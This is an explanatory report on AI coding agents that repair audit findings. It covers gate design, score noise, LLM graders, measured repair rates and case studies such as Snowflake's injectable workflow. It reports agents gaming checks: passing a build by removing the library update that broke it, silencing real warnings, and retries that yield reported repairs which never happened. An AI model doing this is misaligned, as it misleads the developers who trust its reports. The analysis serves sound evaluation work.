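A new-code gate doesn't check whether the agent did its assigned task. An agent that was asked to describe the image but only corrected the spelling mistake would pass, because it added no findings. Only the loop's own check on the original finding would catch this. The gate can also miss a change that makes old code dangerous, such as a new public page that calls an old, unsafe function. If the scanner reports the problem at the old line, a gate that counts only changed lines misses it. A gate may also wrongly block a pull request when a developer moves an old function to another file,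 because the tool may treat every line as new and count findings that were already in the old code.

Sonar also offers a gate for code that agents write or modify, which combines the new-code approach with severity limits. According to Sonar's *Quality gate for agentic AI*, it blocks:

- new reliability or security issues of low severity or above
- new maintainability issues of medium severity or above
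- new dependency risks of low severity or above, meaning risks in outside libraries that the project uses
- coverage below 80% or duplication above 3% on new code

The maintainability limit is looser than in Sonar way, which allows no new issues. Sonar describes the agentic gate as a balance between protection and speed. The gate also adds a dependency condition because an agent may install a library that nobody has examined. SonarQube skips this condition for teams without a separate subscription, so a team could choose the agentic gate and still lack its check for risky libraries.

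### Noise and retries

Page-speed measurements vary even when the code stays the same. Google's *Lighthouse Variability* attributes this to network traffic, server load, other programs on the test machine, the browser itself, and pages that show different adverts or layouts on different visits. Hulce (2019) reported in *Lighthouse Variance One-Pager* that some sites served at least 14 different versions in 25 consecutive visits. One site looked identical on two visits but made 40 network requests on one and more than 170 on the other. Hulce expected scores to stay within 3 points either way once these sources of variation were controlled.

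To see how this affects a gate, suppose a page has a true performance score of 88, the threshold is 90, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. A run passes if its error is at least +2, which is two-thirds of a standard deviation. That happens with probability p = 0.25. The chance that the best of n runs passes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, while the median of three passes if at least two runs do, with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. The same calculation for a page with a true score of 92 gives the chance that a good page passes:

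| How the gate uses the runs | True score 88: chance of passing | True score 92: chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 25% | 75% |
| Median of three | 16% | 84% |
| Median of five | 11% | 89% |
| Best of three | 58% | 98% |
| Worst of three | 2% | 42% |
| Up to five runs, stopping at the first pass | 77% | 99.9% |

Lighthouse CI runs each page three times and by default uses the "optimistic" result, which it defines as the value most likely to pass. For a score, that is the highest of the three. The page at 88 would therefore pass more often than not. Teams can instead choose the median or the "pessimistic" value, the one least likely to pass.

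Adding runs makes a median more reliable, but it also makes a gate that uses the best of n runs easier to pass. Google's sample configuration for experienced teams increases the number of runs to five and keeps the optimistic method for two loading times. If the same settings applied to the score in the example, the page at 88 would have a 77% chance of passing.

In its guidance on variability, Google recommends the median as one way to summarize several runs, and says that the median of five runs is twice as stable as a single run. The normal model gives a similar figure, about 1.9 times. Google also suggests running Lighthouse "up to 5 times until it passes", which it calls a big improvement over not testing at all. That is true for large slowdowns, since a page with a true score of 80 would pass within five runs only about 0.2% of the time. But close to the threshold, retries let through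 most of the pages that should fail.

There is a reasonable case for the optimistic method, because a busy test machine or a slow network usually makes a page look slower than it is, so the fastest run may be closest to the page's real speed. The normal model assumes that errors in both directions are equally likely, so it would exaggerate the problem here. The case is much weaker when the page itself varies, as it did on the site Hulce described. The best run there would probably be the one with 40 requests, even if many visitors received the version with 170.

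Because each rule uses the value most likely to pass, a change could pass by meeting a loading-time limit in one run and a layout limit in another, even if no single run met both. The report that developers read may also show a different score from the one used in the check, because Lighthouse CI uploads the report from the median run, according to web.dev's *Performance monitoring with Lighthouse CI*. For example, a developer could open a report with a score of 88 for a check that passed with 91.

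Less noise helps even if the gate stays the same. If Hulce's range of 3 points represents two standard deviations, the standard deviation is 1.5, and the page at 88 would pass 9% of single runs, 25% of best-of-three gates and 38% of gates with up to five runs. Google recommends dedicated test machines for CI because free and shared ones tend to be volatile.

An audit-and-fix loop adds retries because each attempt by the agent starts another audit. Suppose the agent makes five edits that have no effect on the page's speed, and the gate takes the best of three runs after each edit. The page then has 15 chances to pass. With a standard deviation of 3, the page at 88 would pass 98.7% of the time, and the loop would report a repair that never happened. If the team instead based the final result on the median of five fresh runs, with no retries, the probability of passing would fall back to 11%.

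Comparing a noisy score with the main branch is even harder, because both measurements vary. With one run of each, the difference has a standard deviation of 3√2, or about 4.2 points. A gate that allowed no drop would block about half of the changes that don't affect performance. Allowing a 3-point drop reduces this to 24%, and also using the median of five runs on each side reduces it to about 9%. But ten pull requests could then each lose 3 points and leave the page 30 points worse, unless the team also sets a fixed minimum score or compares each change with an older baseline. Google's *How Lighthouse calculates your overall Performance score* suggests thinking of performance as a distribution of scores instead of a single number, which is most important for gates that check whether a change made the score worse.

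### When a language model gives the score

Some loops ask a language model to review the patch or rate its confidence, as GitHub's and GitLab's agents do. If CI uses that rating to block or merge changes, the model can introduce errors that a fixed formula doesn't make.

A model can give different answers about the same code, so retries are a risk here as well. If a model has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a particular bad patch, and its answers are independent, the patch has a 41% chance of being approved at least once in five attempts. Requiring two approvals out of three reduces the chance of wrong approval to 2.8%.

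Klieber and colleagues got good results by repeating questions, but a majority vote helps only if the model is usually right. If the model would wrongly approve a patch 85% of the time, a vote of three would approve it 94% of the time. Some errors follow a pattern. The SWE-agent system that Xiong and Zhang tested caught nearly all the SQL injections but dismissed most of the weak-hashing flaws. A team that measured only the average error rate would not know that its gate was letting through most flaws of one type.

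A model may be too generous when it grades its own patch. The poor self-checking that shaped ProdPilot's design doesn't prove that models favour their own work, because they might miss the same errors in anyone's code. A team could test for this bias by having two models grade their own and each other's patches, then comparing the grades with the results of independent tests. If each model approved more of its own wrong patches than the other model did, that would be evidence of bias. Using a different model as the grader avoids self-assessment, but both models may still make the same mistakes, such as accepting false assurances, which Liu and Gao found in several models.

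Replacing the language model can change the verdict on unchanged code. In Xiong and Zhang's small test on CodeQL alerts, the OpenHands agent dismissed most of the real vulnerabilities with GPT-5 and none with DeepSeek Chat, so switching models could turn a strict gate into a permissive one. A new Lighthouse version can also change scores, but developers can read the new weights and calculate the effect. They have to measure the effect of a new language model, for example by having the old and new models grade the same patches, whose correct verdicts are known, before CI uses the new one.

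## How often are the fixes correct?

Published repair rates for coding agents range from about a quarter to nearly 97%. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the researchers counted. The same batch of patches can remove most of the findings on a website yet leave at least one on most pages. A patch that removes a finding may also still be wrong.

### Code quality

*CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) presents an agent and tests it on 1,000 SonarQube warnings from 106 open-source Java projects. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap OpenAI model from April 2025, and each warning took about four minutes and cost about 3 cents. One part of the agent classifies each warning as real or false, and another then fixes the real ones and adds comments that suppress the false ones. A patch must meet the four acceptance conditions listed earlier, including a working build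 and passing tests.

Suppressing a warning is sometimes the right fix. In one project, SonarQube advised deleting a seemingly unused private field, but a library generated code that relied on the field, so deleting it would have broken the program. The researchers therefore count a suppression as a correct fix if the warning was false.

The paper's two main results, a plausible rate of 96.8% and a correct rate of 86.3%, come from different samples. The plausible rate covers all 1,000 warnings, of which 968 ended in a patch that passed. The correct rate covers 291 warnings, one for each SonarQube rule that appeared in the projects. One of the researchers checked these by hand and discussed unclear cases with the others. Rarely reported rules count as much as common ones in that sample, so 86.3% is closer to an average over rules than to the success rate on a typical project's backlog.

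In the hand-checked sample of 291 warnings, about one in ten of the patches that passed the checks was wrong, usually because the agent had silenced a real warning. Joos and colleagues give a plausible rate of 89.0% for this sample, or 259 patches, of which 251 were correct and eight were wrong. Those 259 leave out every warning that the agent misclassified. Suppressions pass the checks easily, even when they are mistaken, and 303 of 304 passed across the full set. In the sample, the agent called 100 warnings false, and 19 of those were real. With the misclassified warnings included, between 277 and 283 of the 291 patches must have passed, and 26 to 32 of those were wrong.

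With the same model and acceptance rule, two earlier repair tools, CORE and iSMELL, produced passing patches for 67.6% and 62.8% of the warnings. Some of CodeCureAgent's advantage probably comes from its ability to search the project and edit several files. But 520 of its 1,000 patches changed a single line, and 99.4% of those passed. Only 36 changed more than one file, and 75% of those passed.

The agent may edit the tests in this loop, so they are not a fixed standard. To fix one warning, it replaced a hard-coded line ending with Java's platform-specific one. A test that simulated Windows then failed because it split the output at the wrong line ending. The agent corrected the test, which was reasonable here, but a reviewer has to check such edits as closely as the repair.

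The results provide little evidence about security, because nearly 88% of the warnings concerned maintainability and only 1.2% were vulnerabilities. The researchers also left out projects that didn't build or whose tests were already failing, so a team with a less healthy codebase should expect lower rates.

### Security

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tests security repair more directly. The team, based at Georgia Tech, used 63 crashes from the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The crashes came from artificial vulnerabilities in 24 open-source C and Java projects. The team compared ten combinations of four agent tools (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Copilot) and five models current in February 2026.

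Each agent received the code, an input that crashed the program and the crash log. It had up to three attempts. After each one, an automatic check compiled the patched program, ran the project's tests and replayed the crashing input, and any error went back to the agent. The team then read all 630 resulting patches and sorted them into three groups:

- valid: the patch correctly fixes the vulnerability
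- invalid: the patch fails to compile, fails a test or still crashes
- semantically incorrect: the patch passes every automatic check but is wrong, for instance because it stops the crash and adds a new bug or changes what the program does

The best setups produced correct patches for about 45 of the 63 crashes, and the weakest for about 36. Claude Code with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had managed 33 in an earlier study of the same crashes. Team Atlanta also report what share of the patches that passed the checks were correct. Dividing the number of correct patches by that share gives a rough estimate of how many passed:

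| Setup | Correct patches (of 63) | Share of passing patches that were correct | Patches that passed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | 33 | 62% | 53 |
| Weakest setup, 2026 | about 36 | about 60% | 60 |
| Best setups, 2026 | about 45 | about 80% | 56 |

If these rounded figures are roughly right, the weakest setup of 2026 passed the checks at least as often as the best, but about 24 of its passing patches were wrong, compared with 11 of the best setup's. A team that compared agents by pass rate alone could have chosen the weakest one. The pass rate also doesn't show most of the gain since 2025, because the best agents passed the checks only slightly more often than the older one, but far more of their passing patches were right.

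The researchers found 145 semantically incorrect patches and looked for the causes, sometimes finding more than one per patch. The most common, in 55 cases, was a change to the program's normal behaviour. For example, several agents added a sensible check for a missing value but then left the function early, skipping work that it still had to do. In 38 cases the agent treated the symptom rather than the cause. Some agents, for instance, responded to a write past the end of a buffer by enlarging the buffer, without correcting the faulty length calculation. In 28 cases the agent added a check in the right place but made it too weak.

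Some errors came from misjudging what an attacker controls. In a task based on Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, the flaw was that the program trusted a length stated in the incoming packet, and many agents' patches still used that length. In a variant of the Log4j vulnerability, many agents restricted a dangerous lookup feature to certain protocols when the correct fix was to disable it.

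These patches all blocked the attack when it was replayed, but the agents had the attack input from the start, and a patch can block one input while leaving the flaw open to others.

Team Atlanta ran each setup only once, so small differences may be chance. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent tool, which typically made a difference of a few patches. Judging the patches took some discretion, and the reviewers disagreed about four. The agents used default settings with no special instructions, so a team that adapted them to its own project might do better.

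One improvement was to collect passing patches from several agents and have another model choose among them. The selector had no access to the reviewers' verdicts. Its choices matched or beat the best single agent in the group, and three candidates worked best on average. The researchers think comparing patches makes a weak one easier to recognise, for example because it adds needless checks or touches unrelated code. The method can't help when every candidate is wrong.

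### Accessibility

Three studies of web accessibility repair reach different conclusions. *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* (Oyelayo, Abushaqra and colleagues, 2026) concludes that language models are not reliable enough for complete repairs. *A11YRepair* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system resolves more than three-quarters of violations for less than 2 cents each. *AccessGuru* (Fathallah, Hernández and Staab, 2025) reports a drop of up to 84% in a severity score that gives each violation 1 to 5 points.

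| Study | Model | What it repaired | Who or what judged the result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oyelayo and colleagues | Kimi K2.5 | 308 whole pages, as HTML | axe, an HTML parser and a comparison of page structure | 80.2% of pages improved; 24% to 26% had no violations left |
| Huang and colleagues | o4-mini | Source code of 60 projects, with 8,886 violations | IBM's accessibility checker | 76.8% fewer violations |
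| Fathallah and colleagues | GPT-4 | 250 single violations of syntax or layout | axe | Severity 84% lower; 204 violations corrected |
| Fathallah and colleagues | GPT-4 | 55 labels, descriptions and similar text with the wrong meaning | Two people with web accessibility experience | 53 corrected |

When Huang and colleagues ran their system with Kimi K2.5, the model that Oyelayo's team used, violations fell by 80.6% on a smaller set of ten projects, so the difference in models doesn't explain the gap.

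Much of the difference comes from whether success is counted per violation or per page. If an agent fixes each violation with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, it fully repairs 41% of pages with four violations and only 11% of pages with ten. AccessGuru's task was the easiest in this respect, because the system corrected isolated pieces of HTML and did not reassemble them into a page. Fathallah and colleagues list reassembly as future work, since corrections to nested elements can conflict.

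The studies also seem to count violations differently. Oyelayo and colleagues report an average of 3.98 violations per page before repair, but the twelve most common rules in their data flagged 7,464 elements, or at least 11 per page. Their average therefore appears to count violated rules rather than flagged elements. If so, adding descriptions to 39 of a page's 40 undescribed images would change neither the average nor the page's Lighthouse score. A11YRepair counts each element separately, so the same edit would remove 39 violations.

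In Oyelayo's data, even people found it hard to produce a completely clean page. The published accuracy figures imply that axe still found violations on about 90% of the 331 reference pages that the researchers had corrected themselves. The share of clean pages therefore shows how much work the model left unfinished, but it doesn't show that a developer would have finished that work.

The models also received different input. Oyelayo's system removed the style and script elements from each page and split long pages into chunks. A model given this input often lacks the colours that caused a contrast failure, and it can't check whether an identifier in one chunk also appears in another. The researchers found that the model was good at local repairs, such as adding a missing label, but poor at applying rules that depend on the whole page, such as the order of headings.

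A11YRepair edits the project's source files instead, using screenshots to help, and groups violations that share a cause. Huang and colleagues had first tried three general-purpose repair agents on 250 violations. The agents reduced the number of violations by 12% to 32% when given the whole audit report at once, and by 59% to 73% when given one violation at a time. But handling violations one at a time also raised the number of new violations across the three agents from 6 to 82, and made two of the agents several times as expensive. In one case, an agent added names to two icons in one file, then added a different name for a third icon in the code that all three shared. The names conflicted and created new violations. Grouping the three icons let a single edit repair them all.

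### Do more attempts help?

Oyelayo and colleagues compared a single prompt with an agent that could try up to three times. The agent cost 52% more ($7.50 against $4.92 for all 308 pages) and did no better. After its fixes, 23.7% of pages had no violations, compared with 25.7% for the single prompt. On the first attempt, 67% of pages passed the agent's validation. Another 2% passed on the second, and 31% still failed after the third.

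The acceptance rule probably explains part of this. The paper defines a successful repair as one that leaves fewer violations than before, with valid HTML and a similar page structure. A page that goes from ten violated rules to nine can meet that definition, and nothing then prompts the agent to continue. When a page failed, the agent received general feedback about the page's structure. The paper suggests that naming the exact element at fault might have made the retries more useful.

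The structure test, which about 30% of the patched pages failed, may also have rejected some good repairs. The most common violation in the data was content outside a landmark (a labelled region such as the navigation or the main text). Developers often fix this by wrapping the content in a new element, which changes the page's structure.

Retries worked better when the agent was told which violations remained. Huang and colleagues ran their system for three rounds with Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten projects. Violations had fallen by 75.4% after one round, 86.0% after two and 87.5% after three. The second round cost about $15. The third cost about $11 and added only 1.5 percentage points to the reduction. In AccessGuru, a single retry with feedback raised the number of corrected violations from 184 to 204 out of 250. Whether a retry is worth its cost therefore depends on what the agent is told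 and when it is allowed to stop, as well as on the number of attempts.

### What the accessibility checkers missed

Repairs can create new barriers. In Oyelayo's study, the model gave several elements the same identifier, and it hid some parts of a page from screen readers even though keyboard users could still reach the buttons inside. A11YRepair introduced 679 new violations across the 60 projects, which the 76.8% reduction already takes into account. About 84% of the original violations disappeared, and roughly a third of the violations present after the repairs were new.

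After the third round on the ten projects, Huang and colleagues inspected the violations and patches by hand. They judged 2,433 of the original 2,622 violations to be real. Of these, 277 remained, a reduction of 88.6%. They also found six regressions that the checker had missed. In five, a contrast repair had altered the colours that show the state of a control, such as whether the mouse pointer is over a menu item. The sixth changed the layout slightly.

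The audit supports the checker's overall figure for that system, but the team that built the system also judged its patches. None of the three studies observed disabled people using the repaired pages, so the evidence is more about whether the pages follow the rules than how easy they are to use.

### Pull requests in real projects

Huang's team submitted one randomly chosen patch per open-source project, and maintainers merged 61 of them, including some at Google, Microsoft and Facebook. The paper doesn't give the number submitted, so the acceptance rate is unknown. One maintainer rejected a contrast repair because the project preferred the weaker contrast.

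Larger samples come from AIDev, a collection of pull requests by coding agents on GitHub. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that it contains 932,791 pull requests, including a curated set of 33,596 from 2,807 projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) also drew 33,596 pull requests, using the 1 August 2025 version, so the results describe agents from mid-2025 or earlier.

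*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counted 11,048 closed pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars. Maintainers had merged 6,774 (61%). These pull requests covered all kinds of work, including new features, and the results for fixes alone were worse. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that 1,497 (46%) of 3,225 fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude were closed without a merge.

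That share excludes OpenAI's Codex, because the researchers couldn't reliably identify what Codex had contributed to each fix. In *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), Codex accounts for more than half of the fix-related pull requests in the curated set (4,338 of 8,106), so the 46% can't be generalized to all agents.

The share of pull requests closed without being merged doesn't measure how often the fixes are wrong. A maintainer may close a correct patch because somebody else has already fixed the bug, or because nobody has time to review it. Maintainers also merge patches that turn out to be wrong. In the sample of 11,048 pull requests, 1,249 had no comments from a person, so there is no written evidence of how carefully anyone had read them. The totals also include all kinds of bug fixes, not just repairs of audit findings. An audit-and-fix loop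 starts with a rule and a location, which might make its patches easier to get right than repairs based on vague bug reports.

### Elastic's broken builds

Elastic's *CI/CD pipelines with agentic AI* describes a loop that the search company uses daily. A bot called Renovate opens a pull request whenever one of about 500 outside libraries has a new version. If the update breaks the build, CI starts Claude Code and gives it the log of the failed step. The agent edits the code, reruns the failed tasks and may push its changes only if those tasks pass. The push restarts the whole pipeline, which checks the changes again after the agent has reported success.

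In the first month, the loop covered 45% of the libraries and repaired 24 broken pull requests, which Elastic estimates saved 20 days of development work. Its script labels every failure, but the company doesn't report how many repairs the agent attempted, so the success rate is unknown.

In some early repairs, the agent got the build to pass by removing the version update that had broken it. Elastic then instructed it never to downgrade a library and to prefer failing instead. Without the agent, Renovate's pull requests merged automatically whenever the integration tests passed. Elastic turns off automatic merging for any pull request the agent has edited, so the agent saves engineers the work of writing a fix, but a person still has to approve it.

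### GitHub's fourfold claim and the cost of review

Marcelo Oliveira, a vice-president of product management at GitHub, says in Help Net Security's interview *GitHub Agentic Autofix* that the company has observed a security backlog fix rate four times higher than with people alone. This is GitHub's figure for its own product, and it applies to the previous version of Autofix, which only suggested changes, not to the newer agent.

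Oliveira doesn't give the sample, the period or the definition of a fix. Teams that choose to use Autofix may also be more determined to clear their backlog, which would explain some of the difference. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures how fast alerts close, not how many of the repairs were correct. GitHub's statement that Autofix saved developers more than 1.5 million hours of security review in 2025 doesn't show how many were correct either.

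The interviewer asked what happens if an agent opens 2,000 pull requests overnight. Oliveira replied that customers can group the fixes into campaigns and set their own pace, and advised them to start with flaws that attackers can reach in systems that matter to the business. That limits how many patches reviewers face at once, but doesn't make each patch quicker to judge. If one passing patch in five were wrong, as with the best agents in Team Atlanta's test, a batch of 100 would contain about 20 bad ones, and the reviewer would have no failed checks to help find them.

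Oliveira prefers to judge whether a codebase is getting safer by whether its high-risk exposure falls over time, rather than by repair speed. By that standard, a fourfold fix rate alone doesn't show that the code is safer. Oliveira adds that teams should keep the scope of their scans constant and count verified fixes separately from suppressed or reclassified alerts.

### The Snowflake pull request

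On 18 June 2026, the data company Snowflake merged a pull request that opened one of its public projects to attack. The change affected a GitHub Actions workflow, a script that GitHub runs automatically. This one created a ticket in Jira, Snowflake's internal task tracker, whenever somebody opened an issue on the project. In shortened form, the edit was:

```yaml
# before
env:
  ISSUE_TITLE: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
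run: jq -n --arg title "$ISSUE_TITLE" ...

# after
run: TITLE=$(echo '${{ github.event.issue.title }}' | sed ...)
```

The old version stored the issue's title in a variable, so the shell treated it as text. In the new version, GitHub pastes the title into the command before the shell runs it. A single quotation mark in the title can end the quoted text early, and whatever follows runs as a command. The `sed` step was supposed to clean the title, but it runs after the shell has read the attacker's text as part of the script. This is the same kind of mistake as the SQL injection in the username query.

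The security company Wiz (2026) found the flaw five days later with an AI agent that searches for vulnerabilities. The agent opened an issue with a crafted title and obtained a token that could read Snowflake's Jira projects on engineering and security compliance. Snowflake fixed the workflow the same day, and its logs showed that nobody except Wiz had exploited the flaw.

SC Media (2026) attributed the flaw to a commit co-authored by Copilot Autofix, but Wiz says in its corrected report that it is unclear whether AI helped to write the flawed edit. Autofix was listed as a co-author of the merged change, but its documented contribution was a fix to `jira_close.yml`, and the flaw was in `jira_issue.yml`. Snowflake had squash-merged the pull request, which combines all its edits into a single commit, so credit for one file can appear to cover the whole commit.

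Wiz names no alert that prompted the flawed edit, so the case doesn't show that an audit-and-fix loop replaced safe code with unsafe code in response to a finding. The pull request's title, "Update jira workflows", suggests routine maintenance but doesn't rule out an alert. The case is better evidence that automated checks can miss a flaw. According to Wiz's correction, Copilot reviewed the merged change and reported no problems, and GitHub's security scan examined the final version of the vulnerable file without raising an alert about the injection.

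## Does a clean repeat audit show that the problem is gone?

A clean audit shows only that none of its rules matched the code it examined. GitHub's scan, for example, missed the injection vulnerability in Snowflake's workflow that Wiz later exploited. An agent can follow its instructions honestly, clear every finding and still leave the software unsafe or broken.

A clean repeat audit can miss a flaw simply because no rule covers it, so the agent is never told about it. An edit can also remove the pattern a rule looks for without fixing the weakness. Suppose a scanner flags a program for storing passwords with MD5, an outdated hashing algorithm, and the agent switches to SHA-256. A rule that looks only for outdated algorithms will stop raising the alert. But SHA-256 is fast to compute, so someone who steals the database can still test password guesses very quickly.

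### Precision and recall

Two measures describe how well an audit's findings match the real problems:

```
precision = insecure programs flagged / all programs flagged
recall    = insecure programs flagged / all insecure programs
```

The same definitions apply to individual flaws or web pages. Precision is the chance that a finding is real, and recall is the share of real problems that the audit reports.

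The audit's recall limits how many insecure programs the loop can fix. If there are I insecure programs, the audit flags a share r of them (its recall), and the agent correctly repairs a share f of those flagged, then I × (1 − r × f) remain insecure. With 100 insecure programs and a recall of 40%, an agent that repairs 80% of the flagged programs leaves 68 insecure. An agent that repairs all of them still leaves 60, unless it happens to fix flaws that the audit didn't report. These figures are optimistic, because a flagged program may contain a second flaw that the audit missed.

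Low precision does a different kind of damage, because an agent may edit harmless code that a developer would have left alone.

### Fewer alerts, but few security gains

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) measured both limits and then tested whether scanner alerts led models to write safer code. The study used three models (Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash) and two scanners, Semgrep and Bandit. Each of the three Python benchmarks had its own way of judging security, separate from the scanners.

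The table shows how well the scanners' alerts matched those judgements for working programs that the models wrote without guidance. The BaxBench figures leave out Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, which produced only 12 working applications.

| Benchmark | What decides whether a program is secure | Working programs that were insecure | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus, 140 tasks | Security tests | 62–87% | 4–6% | 75–83% |
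| BaxBench, 84 tasks | Attacks on the running server | 41–61% | 32–42% | 39–68% |
| RiskyPy, 73 tasks | A language model (GPT-5.1) | 46–58% | 80–94% | 48–61% |

The wide range in recall is deliberate. RiskyPy includes only tasks whose solutions triggered scanner alerts, while many SecEvalPlus weaknesses have no pattern that a rule could match. Neither figure is typical of scanners.

Qwen2.5-72B wrote 280 working programs for SecEvalPlus over three runs, so some are different attempts at the same task. In total, 227 of the 280 programs (81.1%) failed at least one security test. The scanners flagged 15 programs, and 12 of those were insecure. They therefore caught 5.3% of the insecure programs (recall, 12/227), and 80% of the programs they flagged were insecure (precision, 12/15).

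If an agent perfectly repaired all 12 insecure programs that the audit flagged and cleared the three false alarms without harm, the repeat audit would find nothing in any of the 280 programs. About 215 of the 227 insecure programs would still be insecure. The audit's 80% precision was no better than picking programs at random, because 81.1% of all the programs were insecure. The rate was the same among the 265 programs that had no alert to begin with, so a clean result gave no information about whether a program in this set was safe.

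Lunghi and colleagues then passed the alerts to the models in several ways. FDSP, an earlier method, is the closest to an audit-and-fix loop. The model writes a whole program, then spends up to five rounds turning the scanner's report into candidate fixes and trying them. The researchers ran it once with Bandit and once with Semgrep. Their own method, Steering, runs Semgrep after each new line. If Semgrep raises an alert, Steering deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and a recommendation to the prompt, and lets the model continue. A variant called Comment adds the warning to the code as a comment.

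The table below compares each method with unguided code on RiskyPy. The first number is the change in the share of tasks with a working program and no alerts. The second is the change in the share with a working program that the independent judge called secure. Both are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant gain in security.

| Guidance | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash |
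|---|---|---|---|
| FDSP with Bandit | +27.4 / −4.1 | +27.9 / −4.1 | +43.8 / +13.7* |
| FDSP with Semgrep | +28.8 / −4.1 | +29.7 / −4.6 | +48.4 / +9.1 |
| Comment | +24.7 / 0.0 | +28.8 / +0.5 | +12.3 / −6.8 |
| Steering | +21.9 / −2.7 | +25.1 / −4.1 | +47.0 / +11.9* |

The share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, so a team that evaluated these methods with the scanner that guided them would have counted 12 successes. The judge confirmed a significant security gain in only two comparisons, both with DeepSeek, and the share of working, secure programs fell slightly in seven.

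Counts calculated from the paper's percentages show how this happens in one of these results. Without guidance, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B wrote 53 working programs for the 73 tasks. Of these, 13 had no alerts, and the judge called 23 secure. Using FDSP with Semgrep, it wrote 34 working programs. None of the 34 had alerts, but the judge called only 20 secure.

The security judge is noisier than the alert count, which could hide some real gains. Two software engineers labelled the same 50 programs and agreed on only 33. The judge agreed with each engineer slightly more often than the engineers agreed with each other, and it matched them on about 85% of the programs they agreed on. The 12 comparisons also leave out PromSec, a method that uses Bandit to score programs but never shows the model an alert. PromSec reduced the share of working programs without alerts for all three models.

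DeepSeek also improved without a scanner. When it criticised and revised its own work, the share of working, secure programs rose by 11.0 points, nearly as much as with Steering. But self-criticism used about 18 times as many output tokens as unguided generation, compared with 1.7 times for Steering.

### What happened after each alert

For Steering, the researchers also looked at what became of each alert. They paired every program with each rule that had interrupted its writing, compared it with the unguided program for the same task, and assigned the first label that applied. These counts cover all three benchmarks:

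| Label | Meaning | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did nothing | The alert remains, or the unguided program was already secure | 60 | 204 | 220 |
| Broke | The unguided program worked, but the guided one doesn't | 24 | 51 | 32 |
| Already broken | The unguided program didn't work | 12 | 30 | 10 |
| Silenced | The alert is gone and the program works, but it is insecure | 9 | 20 | 28 |
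| Solved | The alert is gone, and the program works and is now secure | 1 | 15 | 64 |

Lunghi and colleagues warn that a "silenced" alert may have been properly fixed, because the tests and the judge assess the whole program. If a model properly replaces an unsafe XML parser but the program also has an unrelated flaw, the parser alert still counts as silenced. The silenced counts are therefore upper limits on the number of alerts that disappeared without a real repair. The broke counts are upper limits for the same reason, and the solved counts are lower limits.

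DeepSeek solved two alerts for every program it broke, while Qwen2.5-72B broke more than three programs for every alert it solved. The difference was greatest when a repair required restructuring the code. On a rule that flags `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code, DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 cases and broke none, while Qwen2.5-72B solved two of 63 and broke 23. Qwen2.5-72B could often remove the flagged call but had trouble replacing it without breaking the program.

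### When the finding contradicts the task

BaxBench runs each server in a container, an isolated environment with its own network address. The task requires the model to make the server listen on 0.0.0.0, which means every available network interface, so that the tests can reach it from outside the container. Semgrep flags this setting because it can expose a server to networks that its developer didn't intend. Because the task required this setting, the alert was a false positive.

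Steering's prompt told the models to follow a recommendation only if it didn't conflict with the task. In 79 of the 83 cases where the rule raised an alert and the unguided program worked, the models removed the required setting anyway, which Lunghi and colleagues call overcompliance. Two of the three models never kept it. A typical replacement was an address that only programs inside the same container can reach, so the server runs but can't be used from outside the container.

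The outcome counts list only 38 programs as broken by this rule. The order of the labels probably explains much of the gap, because "Did nothing" comes first and includes any program that was secure without guidance, even if guidance then broke it.

A live attack is a poor test of a repair unless something also checks that legitimate users can still use the application. With DeepSeek, Steering reduced the share of BaxBench applications with alerts from 34.1% to 3.6%, and the share that attackers could exploit from 32.1% to 22.2%. But the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, and some attacks failed only because they couldn't connect. The share of applications that were both working and secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. With FDSP and Bandit, none of the DeepSeek applications could be exploited, but only 2.4% of them worked.

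The models didn't always remove behaviour that the scanner flagged. Another rule flags requests to web addresses that a program receives while running, and many RiskyPy tasks require such requests. DeepSeek kept the flagged behaviour in 53.4% of those cases. An instruction to ignore conflicting alerts is therefore unreliable, though not useless, much like the instructions to be sceptical in Liu and Gao's triage experiments. The researchers recommend filtering out conflicting alerts before they reach the model.

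The models in this study were small or medium-sized, and the two Qwen models date from 2024. They wrote single pieces of code without the tools of a coding agent, so they couldn't explore a project, start the server or run its tests. An agent that tried to connect to the server from outside the container would have a good chance of noticing the mistake. The scanners used standard rules not adapted to the tasks, and only 11 of Semgrep's 225 rules interrupted Steering. CodeQL, which follows data through a program more closely, was too slow to run after every line. A stronger agent would probably break fewer programs than the Qwen models did, but it would still receive no alert about the 215 insecure programs in the SecEvalPlus example.

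### Accessibility checkers have the same gap

In 2021 the web developer Manuel Matuzović gave a conference talk on building a site that was as inaccessible as possible but had a perfect Lighthouse score. According to Web Directions' *Building the most inaccessible site possible with a perfect Lighthouse score*, his experiment was meant to prove that a score of 100 doesn't mean a site is perfectly accessible. One specially built page shows that this can happen, but not how often.

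The UK Government Digital Service built an inaccessible page to count the barriers that checkers miss. *What we found when we tested tools on the world’s least-accessible webpage* (2017) reports that the page contained 143 deliberate barriers in 19 categories, including some that the team expected the tools to miss, such as flashing content without a warning.

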